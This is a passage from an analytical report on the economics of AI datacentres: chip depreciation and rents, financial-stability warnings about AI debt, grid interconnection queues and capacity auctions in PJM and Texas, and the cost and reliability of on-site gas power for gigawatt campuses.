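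So far, older chips have held their value much better than that. The H100 has lost less than half its price in four years, according to data from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, cited in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026). Spreading its cost evenly over six years would leave it at 33% of its original price after four years, and spreading it over four would leave nothing. The A100, which is almost seven years old, still sells for about 25% of its original price. The newer B200 sells for 58% more than at its launch a year earlier.

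Rental prices have also risen. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the computing marketplace Ornn, found in October that H100 rents had risen by 35% since January and B200 rents by 120%. Rents for every model it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been under a steady six-year decline. Silicon Data's index shows a smaller rise for the B200, from $4.40 to $5.73 an hour by mid-September, according to 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*.

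Some customers are also signing long contracts for old chips. CoreWeave has rented out A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020, on contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extends the life of older GPUs. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

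This evidence counts heavily against the claim that chips become worthless in three or four years regardless of demand. It is a much weaker guide to their value in a bust, because all these prices come from a shortage. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100 rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in one month, moving between about $2.50 and more than $3 along the way. Prices that can rise that fast can probably fall as fast, especially if lenders to several failed companies sell racks at once.

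### How the official warnings changed

Official concern grew during the year. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system, because equity paid for most of the boom, according to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*. In January 2026 *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the risks to stability moderate. In April the IMF still expected an AI slowdown to have a modest effect on financial stability.

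By October, the IMF listed an AI correction among its three main risks. Hyperscalers were issuing 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* in The Business Times. The IMF also saw growing evidence that AI might need less investment than companies had assumed. However, Bentzien (2026) reports in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* that the IMF noted the main AI companies had been profitable.

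In November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It put the hyperscalers' combined debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Moody's estimates that the off-balance-sheet part alone has grown from $350 billion in 2023 to $2.8 trillion. The European Central Bank warned the same month that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together, so several investments could lose value at once.

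Those totals include future rent and purchases, so they are much larger than any likely loss. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp estimates that a $10 trillion to $14 trillion fall in the value of AI-linked shares would cause credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6–13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion of debt he analysed. Private-credit funds would lose money first, and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them would bear much of the losses. Hepp expects the losses to emerge gradually through failed refinancings and delayed projects.

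Between June and mid-November, the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value, about a third of the loss in Hepp's scenario. The Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, but customers kept paying during that decline.

Banks are also more exposed than Hepp's list of first losers might suggest. According to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer that banks hold roughly half of about $1.4 trillion of debt in off-balance-sheet structures. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* points out that banks also lend to private-credit funds. The IMF wants regulators to limit banks' exposure to AI, which would make the financial system safer but leave less money for new sites.

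### What a bust would leave behind

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed. By 2001, only 5% of the installed capacity was in use, according to Dubach, and the rest took about a decade to fill, during which several dozen companies went bankrupt. The original investors lost heavily, but internet companies later used the cables.

AI chips differ from that fibre because customers are using nearly all of them now. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but the companies laying cable acted on a false claim that it was doubling every 100 days. At one doubling a year, use should have risen from 5% to 100% in a little over four years. It took longer, probably because better equipment also let each fibre carry more data. AI chips could similarly end up unused if software improvements cut the computing needed for each task faster than demand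 grows.

Idle chips also go out of date faster than unused fibre did, as Money Morning's *When AI Factories Age Out Before the Next One Opens* (2026) argues. If Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus stood empty for three years, its IT equipment would lose $14 billion in value, assuming a six-year life, while the building and power equipment would lose only about $2 billion. The grid connection might gain value if power stayed scarce, though the next generation of racks could need different cooling and wiring.

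If a campus's owner went bankrupt, the campus would more likely be sold than stand empty, because running it costs far less than building it. If lenders sold Foxconn's $47 billion campus for half price while it was still new, the buyer's yearly cost, including electricity, would fall from $9.8 billion to about $5.5 billion. AI developers with cash or paying customers could then get more computing for their money. The gain would fade as the chips aged, because few companies would build new sites while existing ones sold for less than they cost to build.

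Computing would become cheap only if demand fell. If lenders withdrew while customers still wanted more computing, rents would rise and owners of finished sites would benefit. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson said in October that slower financing makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable. Higher rents would also help some weak borrowers repay their debts, so a credit squeeze without a fall in demand could partly correct itself.

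Some buildings might never be reused. According to TPR's *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?* (2026), Hartford, Connecticut, began demolishing a five-storey computing centre in October 2026, 18 years after Bank of America closed it. The mayor called it an almost $10 million problem for the city. The building dated from 1968 and was tiny by current standards, so it is a poor guide to the value of a modern campus with a large power connection. But unless a developer has agreed in advance to clear an abandoned site, local taxpayers may have to pay for the work.

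## Getting power from the grid

A developer can have the money, buildings and chips for a campus and still wait years for electricity. Connecting a large user to the grid, known as interconnection, requires a formal request, an engineering study and usually new equipment. The region also needs enough power plants to meet the extra demand.

Two grid regions illustrate the problem. PJM runs the largest in the US, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. In both regions, local utilities own most of the lines and deal directly with customers.

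### From request to connection

The developer first asks the utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload. According to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers* (2026), the Texas study is mainly meant to check whether there are enough wires to carry power from the plants to the new user.

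A gigawatt site draws so much power at a single point that existing substations and lines often can't supply it. The utility then has to build a substation and perhaps new high-voltage lines, which need permits and land along the whole route. Large transformers are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in 2025.

The study alone can take about two years in PJM. In November 2026, PJM proposed a single 12-month study for new users and new power plants, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM said this should be twice as fast as the current process. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so developers would get the first results in late 2028. Construction can take much longer than the study. In 2024, the utility Dominion warned that large new datacentres in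 Northern Virginia might wait up to seven years.

Texas has no comparable figure, but the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says some projects have met every requirement and still waited for years, according to KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026). Many projects now face an open-ended wait, because ERCOT stopped giving datacentres of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power on 3 August 2026, after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that the pause had ended, although the state had resumed issuing environmental permits.

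### Why so many requests are not real

More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the grid in Texas in August 2026, and about 90% of them were datacentres. Together they had asked for more than 474 GW, over five times the most power Texas has ever used at once. Less than two years earlier, the total had been 63 GW.

Most of those projects will never be built, because asking for power has cost very little. A developer could join the queue by filling in an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), and speculators joined without a site or financing. Serious developers also apply in several places and build wherever they can connect on the best terms. A company that wants one 1 GW campus but applies at five sites adds 5 GW to the queue.

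These requests delay the real ones. ERCOT designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects and received 225 new requests in 2025. It studied each request separately. By the time engineers finished a study, newer requests nearby had often made it out of date, and the engineers had to redo it.

ERCOT now plans to study projects in groups, starting with those that have made the most progress. In September it provisionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW of demand, in the top tier for its first group. It placed another 127.9 GW in a second tier and excluded 302.2 GW. Even the top tier is larger than the roughly 50 GW used by all the world's AI datacentres, so it may include a lot of requested power that nobody will use soon. By early 2026, large users with only about 7.5 GW of demand had connected, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (2026).

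PJM only launched a registry of large users in October 2026, so its forecasts are the nearest equivalent to the Texas queue. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from datacentres. It thinks datacentre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The best evidence that many requests are speculative comes from Ohio, which is part of PJM. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved a tariff under which new datacentres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted power for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The utility, AEP Ohio, had received requests for about 30 GW. Requests fell to about 13 GW once developers had to commit money.

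### Buying enough capacity for the peak

Even if the wires are ready, the region needs enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest. PJM's standard is that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. To meet it, PJM currently aims for 20% more generating capacity than its forecast peak demand.

PJM buys most of this capacity at auction. A plant owner who sells capacity promises to have the plant available for a future year, from June to May, and is paid separately for any electricity the plant produces. PJM counts each plant at less than its full output because it might not be running when power is scarcest. Customers can also sell capacity by agreeing to use less power at those times.

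The prices and reserves in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total | Target reserve | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
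| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The last three auction prices were all at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that when PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 and the total was $29.7 billion. The actual auction still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement. PJM can probably meet demand despite that shortfall, but it will have less in reserve if several plants fail during a heatwave or cold spell.

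High prices have so far attracted very little new supply. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. It took place about 23 months before the delivery year, which left too little time to build a large gas plant from scratch. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), an inquiry by New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors are wary because they don't know how much datacentre demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may also discourage some investors.

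### The datacentres' share and household bills

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that datacentres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest capacity auction, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total. The monitor compares what the auction cost with what it would have cost without datacentre demand.

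The share is this large because PJM pays every seller the same price. When supply is tight, a few extra gigawatts of demand raise the price of all the capacity it buys, including capacity for homes and shops. A datacentre that pays in full for its own capacity can therefore still raise the price for everyone else.

At $325 per megawatt-day, 1 GW of capacity costs a datacentre's owner $119 million a year, about 1.4% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of Foxconn's gigawatt campus. Higher capacity prices are therefore unlikely to discourage many AI companies from building.

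For a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, the cost would rise from $21 a year at the 2024/25 price to $237 at the latest one, or by about $18 a month. Actual bills vary a good deal, partly because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts and so don't pay the auction price for all their capacity. mestes explains in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS* that utilities can also divide the cost unequally between homes and businesses, subject to review by state regulators. The price for the current year is already $329.17 per megawatt-day, so most of the increase has taken effect.

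New transmission lines also add to bills. Maryland's consumer advocate calculates that, under PJM's rules, customers in the state will pay about $1.6 billion over ten years for lines needed mainly because of datacentres, few of which are in Maryland.

PJM's next auction runs from 9 to 15 December 2026. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the monitor expects datacentre forecasts to add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. Consumer advocates from five states want the auction postponed, arguing that customers should not pay for datacentres that may never open. PJM replies that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable, and that the cap will stop the price from rising. Buying too much capacity would waste customers' money, but if PJM buys too little and the datacentres do open, it can't make up the shortfall quickly.

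### Who should pay for new supply

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their datacentres. According to the Energy Department, this Ratepayer Protection Pledge requires large users to fund the power plants and other infrastructure they need (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

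Bowring says companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because datacentres and households buy capacity in the same auction. Bowring wants datacentres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. That would keep their demand from raising the price for everyone else, and the long contracts would give investors more reason to build.

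PJM has proposed something similar as a one-time measure. It would buy up to 6,831 MW, the full shortfall from the July auction, on contracts of up to 15 years. The average price would be capped at $555 per MW per day, so buying the full amount would cost up to about $1.4 billion a year. The federal regulator approved most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because it wasn't satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026).

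Under the amended plan that PJM (2026) filed in October, areas where large users are growing fastest would pay the most. PJM would take bids in March 2027 and announce the results in May. The new plants would not have to open until the 2032/33 delivery year, so the plan may do little for campuses due in 2028.

PJM might also buy far less than it first intended. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts of large-user demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The amended plan encourages utilities to forecast cautiously, since a higher forecast would increase their customers' share of the bill. Such a large revision supports the consumer advocates' view that earlier forecasts were too high.

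States can protect other customers through their own tariffs. In November 2025, Virginia approved one that requires Dominion's new large customers to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and at least 60% of the generation capacity. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 earlier that year. The law requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

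The Texas law also introduces a $100,000 fee. The fee is too small to deter anyone planning a $47 billion campus, so the disclosure rule and the upgrade costs should do more to shorten the queue. A draft standard contract would add minimum payments based on the peak demand a customer signs up for.

These rules could still change. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on datacentres after she takes office in January, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

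### The federal interconnection proceeding

In October 2025 the Energy Department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for connecting large users promptly and without discrimination. FERC regulates electricity transmission between states, while states regulate local utilities and retail prices. This division matters because a datacentre is a retail customer but can affect the grid across several states.

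On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates, which include PJM but not ERCOT, to justify their rules or propose better ones. It asked them to address five matters: faster studies, fair division of costs, sites with their own generation, services for flexible users, and joint studies of datacentres and the plants that supply them. FERC did not issue one national rule, and Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders changed no rules by themselves.

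The operators filed most of their proposals in November. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, so the proceeding has not yet sped up connections.

FERC has rejected a PJM plan to let datacentres connect before there was enough generation to supply them. In return, they would have lost power first in a shortage unless they had arranged new supply. FERC found in October that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States can still decide which customers lose power first. Texas has partly done so through Senate Bill 6, which requires new large users to accept being cut off in an emergency.

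FERC is also concerned about datacentres disconnecting without warning. After several disturbances in which datacentres caused or worsened instability, it has ordered the body that sets US grid reliability standards to propose rules for datacentres by the end of 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

### Connecting sooner by using less at the peak

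Grid operators build for peak demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A datacentre that could use less power during the busiest hours might connect without waiting for new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much of this flexible demand the grid could accept.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together cover 95% of US peak demand. It treated the highest past summer and winter peaks in each area as the most the system could serve. It then added a constant new load and calculated how much of that load would have to switch off to keep the total from exceeding those peaks. For example, if the past peak was 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW, the new users have to cut back whenever other demand exceeds 95 GW. If other demand reaches 97 GW, they cut 2 GW and keep 3 GW.

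The researchers increased the new load until it lost a set share of the electricity it would otherwise use in a year. The last column below shows what the lost running time would cost the owner of Foxconn's campus, valuing a full year of running time at $8.5 billion.

| Electricity given up | New load the grid could accept | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length | Cost to a 1 GW campus |
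|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | $21 million a year |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | $43 million a year |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | $85 million a year |

The reductions are mostly partial. At the 0.5% level, they are spread over 177 hours but lose only as much electricity as 44 hours of complete shutdown, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load. Even at 1%, a year of reductions costs much less than the $700 million lost to a one-month delay, so most AI companies should be willing to accept some interruptions to connect earlier.

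One early trial suggests that AI chips can operate under such cuts. In 2025 the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia GPUs in Phoenix by 25% for three hours by slowing or delaying less urgent work. This reduction is close to the average cut in the Duke estimate. But the trial was small, since 256 GPUs fill fewer than four modern racks, and a campus that serves users around the clock might have less work it could delay.

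The main objection to the Duke estimate is that it ignores transmission. A region may have spare generation in most hours but no line that can carry a gigawatt to a particular site. Camus Energy, encoord and researchers at Princeton University addressed this in late 2025 by modelling individual sites in PJM. They found that datacentres could connect three to five years sooner if they combined flexible use of the grid with their own capacity, such as batteries or generators. This supports the case for flexibility, but datacentre owners would have to buy extra equipment as well as pause some computing.

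Past peaks may also overstate what the grid can serve in future, because old plants close and others need maintenance in spring and autumn. New datacentres whose operators insist on constant power also use up the spare capacity. PJM is already short of reserves, so it could not safely rely on the full 18 GW that the study found for its region at the 0.5% level.

Flexibility also could accommodate only a fraction of the Texas queue. The study found room for about 10 GW there, compared with 66.4 GW in ERCOT's top tier alone. Still, 10 GW would supply several of the largest campuses now planned.

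PJM is starting to offer this option. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for sites that have their own generation and are willing to limit their use of the grid. These include temporary service while upgrades are under way, guaranteed service up to a fixed amount, and service that PJM can interrupt. In June 2026, FERC extended these services to more customers with their own generation, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

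### Entergy's gas plants for Hyperion

In some states the local utility owns power plants as well as lines, and it can build new plants for a single large customer. Entergy Louisiana is doing this for Meta's Hyperion campus. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulator let Entergy build three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. Two are near the campus and the third is in the south of the state. Entergy planned to open them in 2028 and 2029, about four or five years after it applied.

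The plants supply the grid, and Meta buys its electricity from Entergy like any other customer. The plants cost about $1.4 billion per gigawatt, very little compared with the chips they will power. The three plants can't supply the 5 GW that Hyperion may eventually draw, and in March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced plans for seven more.

The main risk for other customers is that Meta's contract for the first three plants lasts 15 years, while a gas plant usually runs for 30 years or more. Utilities recover the cost of a plant gradually through the prices they charge. If Entergy spreads the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years and Meta leaves after 15, $1.6 billion will be unrecovered. Divided equally among Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, that is about $1,450 each, before any profit or interest. Industrial users would pay much more than households, but households would probably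 pay some of it.

Customers may never face that cost. Meta could renew its contract, or Entergy could use the plants to serve other users and replace older plants. Entergy expects Meta's payments to cover the cost of the plants during the contract and contribute to shared expenses such as storm repairs. Meta's right to leave the buildings after four years doesn't automatically end its separate power contract. But other customers are exposed to fuel prices, since large new gas plants could raise demand for gas. Those customers will also help pay for a transmission line costing about $550 million.

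Entergy has good reason to accept this arrangement, because a regulated utility earns a return on what it invests. State regulators therefore have to judge whether the contract protects other customers from bearing the plant's cost if AI demand is lower than expected. A contract as long as the plant's life, or a large exit fee, would move most of that risk to Meta.

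## Gas plants built for a single datacentre

Entergy needs four or five years to take its Hyperion plants from application to operation. Many developers don't want to wait that long, so they are building power plants next to their datacentres. Engineers call this on-site or behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity stays on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Almost all of these plants run on natural gas. The fastest have started within months, but their electricity costs more, and a site with no grid connection has no other supply when a machine breaks down.

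### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. A simple-cycle plant then releases the exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water and drive a steam turbine, which makes the plant 50 to 80% more efficient. Utilities usually choose combined-cycle plants for steady power, but the largest turbines take years to arrive and another two years or more to install.

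Most datacentre developers therefore buy smaller machines. An aeroderivative turbine is essentially a jet engine bolted to the ground, and a crew can install one in two to four weeks. Industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on land, which makes them a little cheaper and slower to start. Piston engines resemble car engines but are much larger, and an 11 MW model can be 14 metres long. In a fuel cell, oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide without burning anything.

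| Machine | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Efficiency | Cost per kW | CO2 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | about 400 MW per large gas turbine | several years, plus at least two to build | about 60% | $2,000 | 0.3 tonnes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 | 0.45–0.54 tonnes |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 | 0.45–0.54 tonnes |
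| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 | 0.45 tonnes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | months, for one recent order | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | 0.32–0.37 tonnes |

Most of these figures come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a guide by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The combined-cycle cost is from Martos (2026), who tracks gas plants for the non-profit Global Energy Monitor. The engine efficiency is a rough calculation from one Texas campus, which has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to run about 750 MW of engines. The last column assumes that burning gas emits 53 kg of CO2 per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat.

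Turbines and piston engines cost about the same, so the supplier with a good delivery date tends to win the order, almost regardless of the other specifications, Pandey and colleagues find. At one of Meta's plants in New Albany, Ohio, the energy company Williams is combining 15 turbines of three different models with 15 engines, which will complicate maintenance. Utilities buy few piston engines, so datacentres face less competition for them. The engine capacity planned for US datacentres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, by Martos's count.

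### How many machines make a firm gigawatt

Over the past ten years, the US grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. A single turbine or engine is out of service much more often than that for repairs and routine maintenance, so an off-grid plant needs spare units to deliver firm power, meaning power available whenever the datacentre needs it.

Suppose a site needs 1 GW and buys 30 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. It needs 34 of them running, since 33 would supply only 990 MW. If it buys 36, an average of 34.2 will be available, but about 27% of the time three or more will be out at once and the site will be short of power.

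If the machines fail independently, the chance that at least m out of n are available is the sum, for k from 0 to n − m, of C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n−k), where k is the number out of service and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The site has enough power 99.92% of the time with 41 turbines, just short of the grid's record, and 99.98% of the time with 42. The table repeats the calculation for a small engine and a very large turbine, with the same 95% availability.

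| Unit | Needed for 1 GW | Installed to match the grid | Total capacity | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW engine | 236 | 262 | 1,114 MW | 11% |
| 30 MW turbine | 34 | 42 | 1,260 MW | 26% |
| 400 MW turbine | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW | 140% |

Large turbines lose much of their advantage in an off-grid plant because each spare turbine is so big. Small engines need little spare capacity but a lot of maintenance labour. A 2 GW plant with 500 engines might need about 40 minor services a week.

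Real plants can do better than this calculation by scheduling maintenance for quiet periods, but they can also do worse because some problems affect every machine at once. A broken pipeline would stop them all, and hot weather reduces the output of turbines just as the chillers need more electricity. Some owners keep a grid connection as a backup, but it may cover only part of the load. A 1,000 MW datacentre with a 250 MW connection would still have to shed 750 MW if its whole plant failed.

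Owners can also buy fewer spares and accept more interruptions. This suits model training better than serving users, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy.

### Why the plants need batteries

Training also puts an unusual strain on a power plant. Thousands of chips calculate at once, then pause together to exchange results. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that demand can therefore drop from full power to nearly nothing in a fraction of a second. Even a fast piston engine takes about seven seconds to go from zero to full output. A generator speeds up when it produces more power than the chips use and slows down when it produces less. A large enough change can trip the site's circuit breakers.

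*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that demand at xAI's Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out the shafts of the turbines and generators. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

A battery absorbs power when demand drops and returns it when demand rises. If demand alternates each second between 600 MW and 1,000 MW, the generators can run steadily at 800 MW while the battery alternately absorbs and supplies 200 MW. Each swing moves only 0.06 MWh, so the battery needs high power but very little storage. It needs more storage to cover for a failed generator. Supplying the output of a 30 MW turbine for ten minutes, while a spare starts up, takes 5 MWh.

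Developers are pairing gas plants with large batteries. Williams is building a 350 MW plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, with 339 MW of batteries that can run for two hours. Batteries can help keep the turbines' output steady, which keeps pollution down because the low-emission burners in modern turbines generally work properly only above about half of full power.

Fuel cells need even more support to handle sudden swings in demand. Oracle plans 2.45 GW of them at Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the site would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that store a little energy and release it very quickly. The largest existing supercapacitor installation they cite is 58 MW, so the design carries considerable risk.

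### What the electricity costs

One gigawatt used all year is 8.76 million MWh (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Meta could pay Williams $140 to $160 per MWh in New Albany, according to PerfScience's *Why off-grid gas power is rising*. The table assumes $150 per MWh for on-site power and $80 for grid power, close to what large US industrial customers have paid for grid power in recent years.

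| Supply | Price per MWh | Cost of 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $80 | $0.70 billion |
| On-site gas | $150 | $1.31 billion |
| Difference | $70 | $0.61 billion |

Lower fuel efficiency explains only a small part of the difference. With gas at $4 per million BTU, a simple-cycle turbine at 37% efficiency uses $37 of fuel per MWh, compared with $23 for a combined-cycle plant. Most of the rest probably comes from spare units, batteries and the owner's aim of recovering the cost of the plant within a 10-year contract.

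The extra $0.61 billion a year for electricity is 9% of the $7.0 billion yearly cost of the racks in Foxconn's gigawatt campus. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of rented AI capacity brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so a one-year delay would lose as much revenue as the higher electricity price would add in costs over 16 to 20 years.

That comparison overstates the advantage of on-site power, because an owner who learns of the delay early enough can postpone buying the chips. With $11 billion of annual revenue, a campus that costs $8.5 billion a year plus $0.7 billion for grid electricity earns a profit of $1.8 billion. If the owner postpones the chips, a year's delay loses that profit, which is about as much as three years of the extra cost of on-site power. On-site gas is still worth buying if it saves a year, but a company that rents out chips has good reason to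 look for cheaper power later.

Frontier labs have less reason to care about the price of electricity. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins of at least 90%. At that rate, an off-grid plant serving 1 GW of IT power, which they estimate would cost $5 billion, would pay for itself in about 20 days. Labs can't be earning this much per gigawatt on average. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $67 billion a year, from well over 1 GW, though it uses most of its computing for research. But even a fifth of the estimated revenue per gigawatt would make the price of electricity a minor concern.

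### VoltaGrid's engines in Shackelford County

The largest engine plant close to operation is in Shackelford County, Texas, on a campus that OpenAI will use through Oracle. The developer, Vantage Data Centers, is constructing ten buildings at once, with a total of 1.4 GW of IT power. VoltaGrid, which builds and runs gas-engine plants for datacentres, is supplying more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each.

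The plan that Pandey and colleagues describe has 2.3 GW of engines, 64% more than the IT power. Most of the excess is for electrical losses and for cooling on the hottest days, which raise the site's peak demand to about 2.0–2.1 GW. The rest is spare capacity of 10 to 17%, in line with the 11% calculated above for engines of this size. VoltaGrid has since applied to install up to 620 engines totalling 2.6 GW, but in November 2026 it had a permit for only 210 of them, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects through permits and satellite photographs.

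VoltaGrid typically pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the voltage and frequency. The condensers also supply the surge of current that a circuit breaker needs to detect a short circuit. A grid-connected site would get this current from the grid.

VoltaGrid sells electricity rather than equipment. Under its long-term contracts it designs, maintains and operates the plant, and promises a certain capacity and reliability. Oracle announced its deal with VoltaGrid in October 2025, separately from its arrangement with Vantage. Holbrook and colleagues warn that under separate contracts, a tenant may have to pay for a finished building that has no power, or for a power plant with no building to supply. Some developers avoid this by selling hyperscalers the datacentre and the plant together.

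OpenAI's contracts with Oracle for the Shackelford and Project Jupiter campuses are worth more than $150 billion, and both campuses depend on power generated on site.

### Chevron's Kilby plant for Microsoft

Chevron's planned Kilby plant in Texas would be slightly larger. In June 2026, Chevron signed a 20-year contract to sell Microsoft 2.67 GW of the plant's power. It does not yet have an air permit, and the state's environmental regulator plans to vote on 16 December on whether to grant one.

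Running at full output all year, 2.67 GW of capacity would generate 23.4 million MWh. At an illustrative price of $100 per MWh, Microsoft would pay $2.3 billion a year, or $47 billion over the 20-year contract, about the price of Foxconn's gigawatt campus. If each set of chips lasts six years, Microsoft would probably replace them three times during the contract. A contract this long therefore makes sense only if Microsoft expects to want a datacentre on the site well after today's chips are obsolete.

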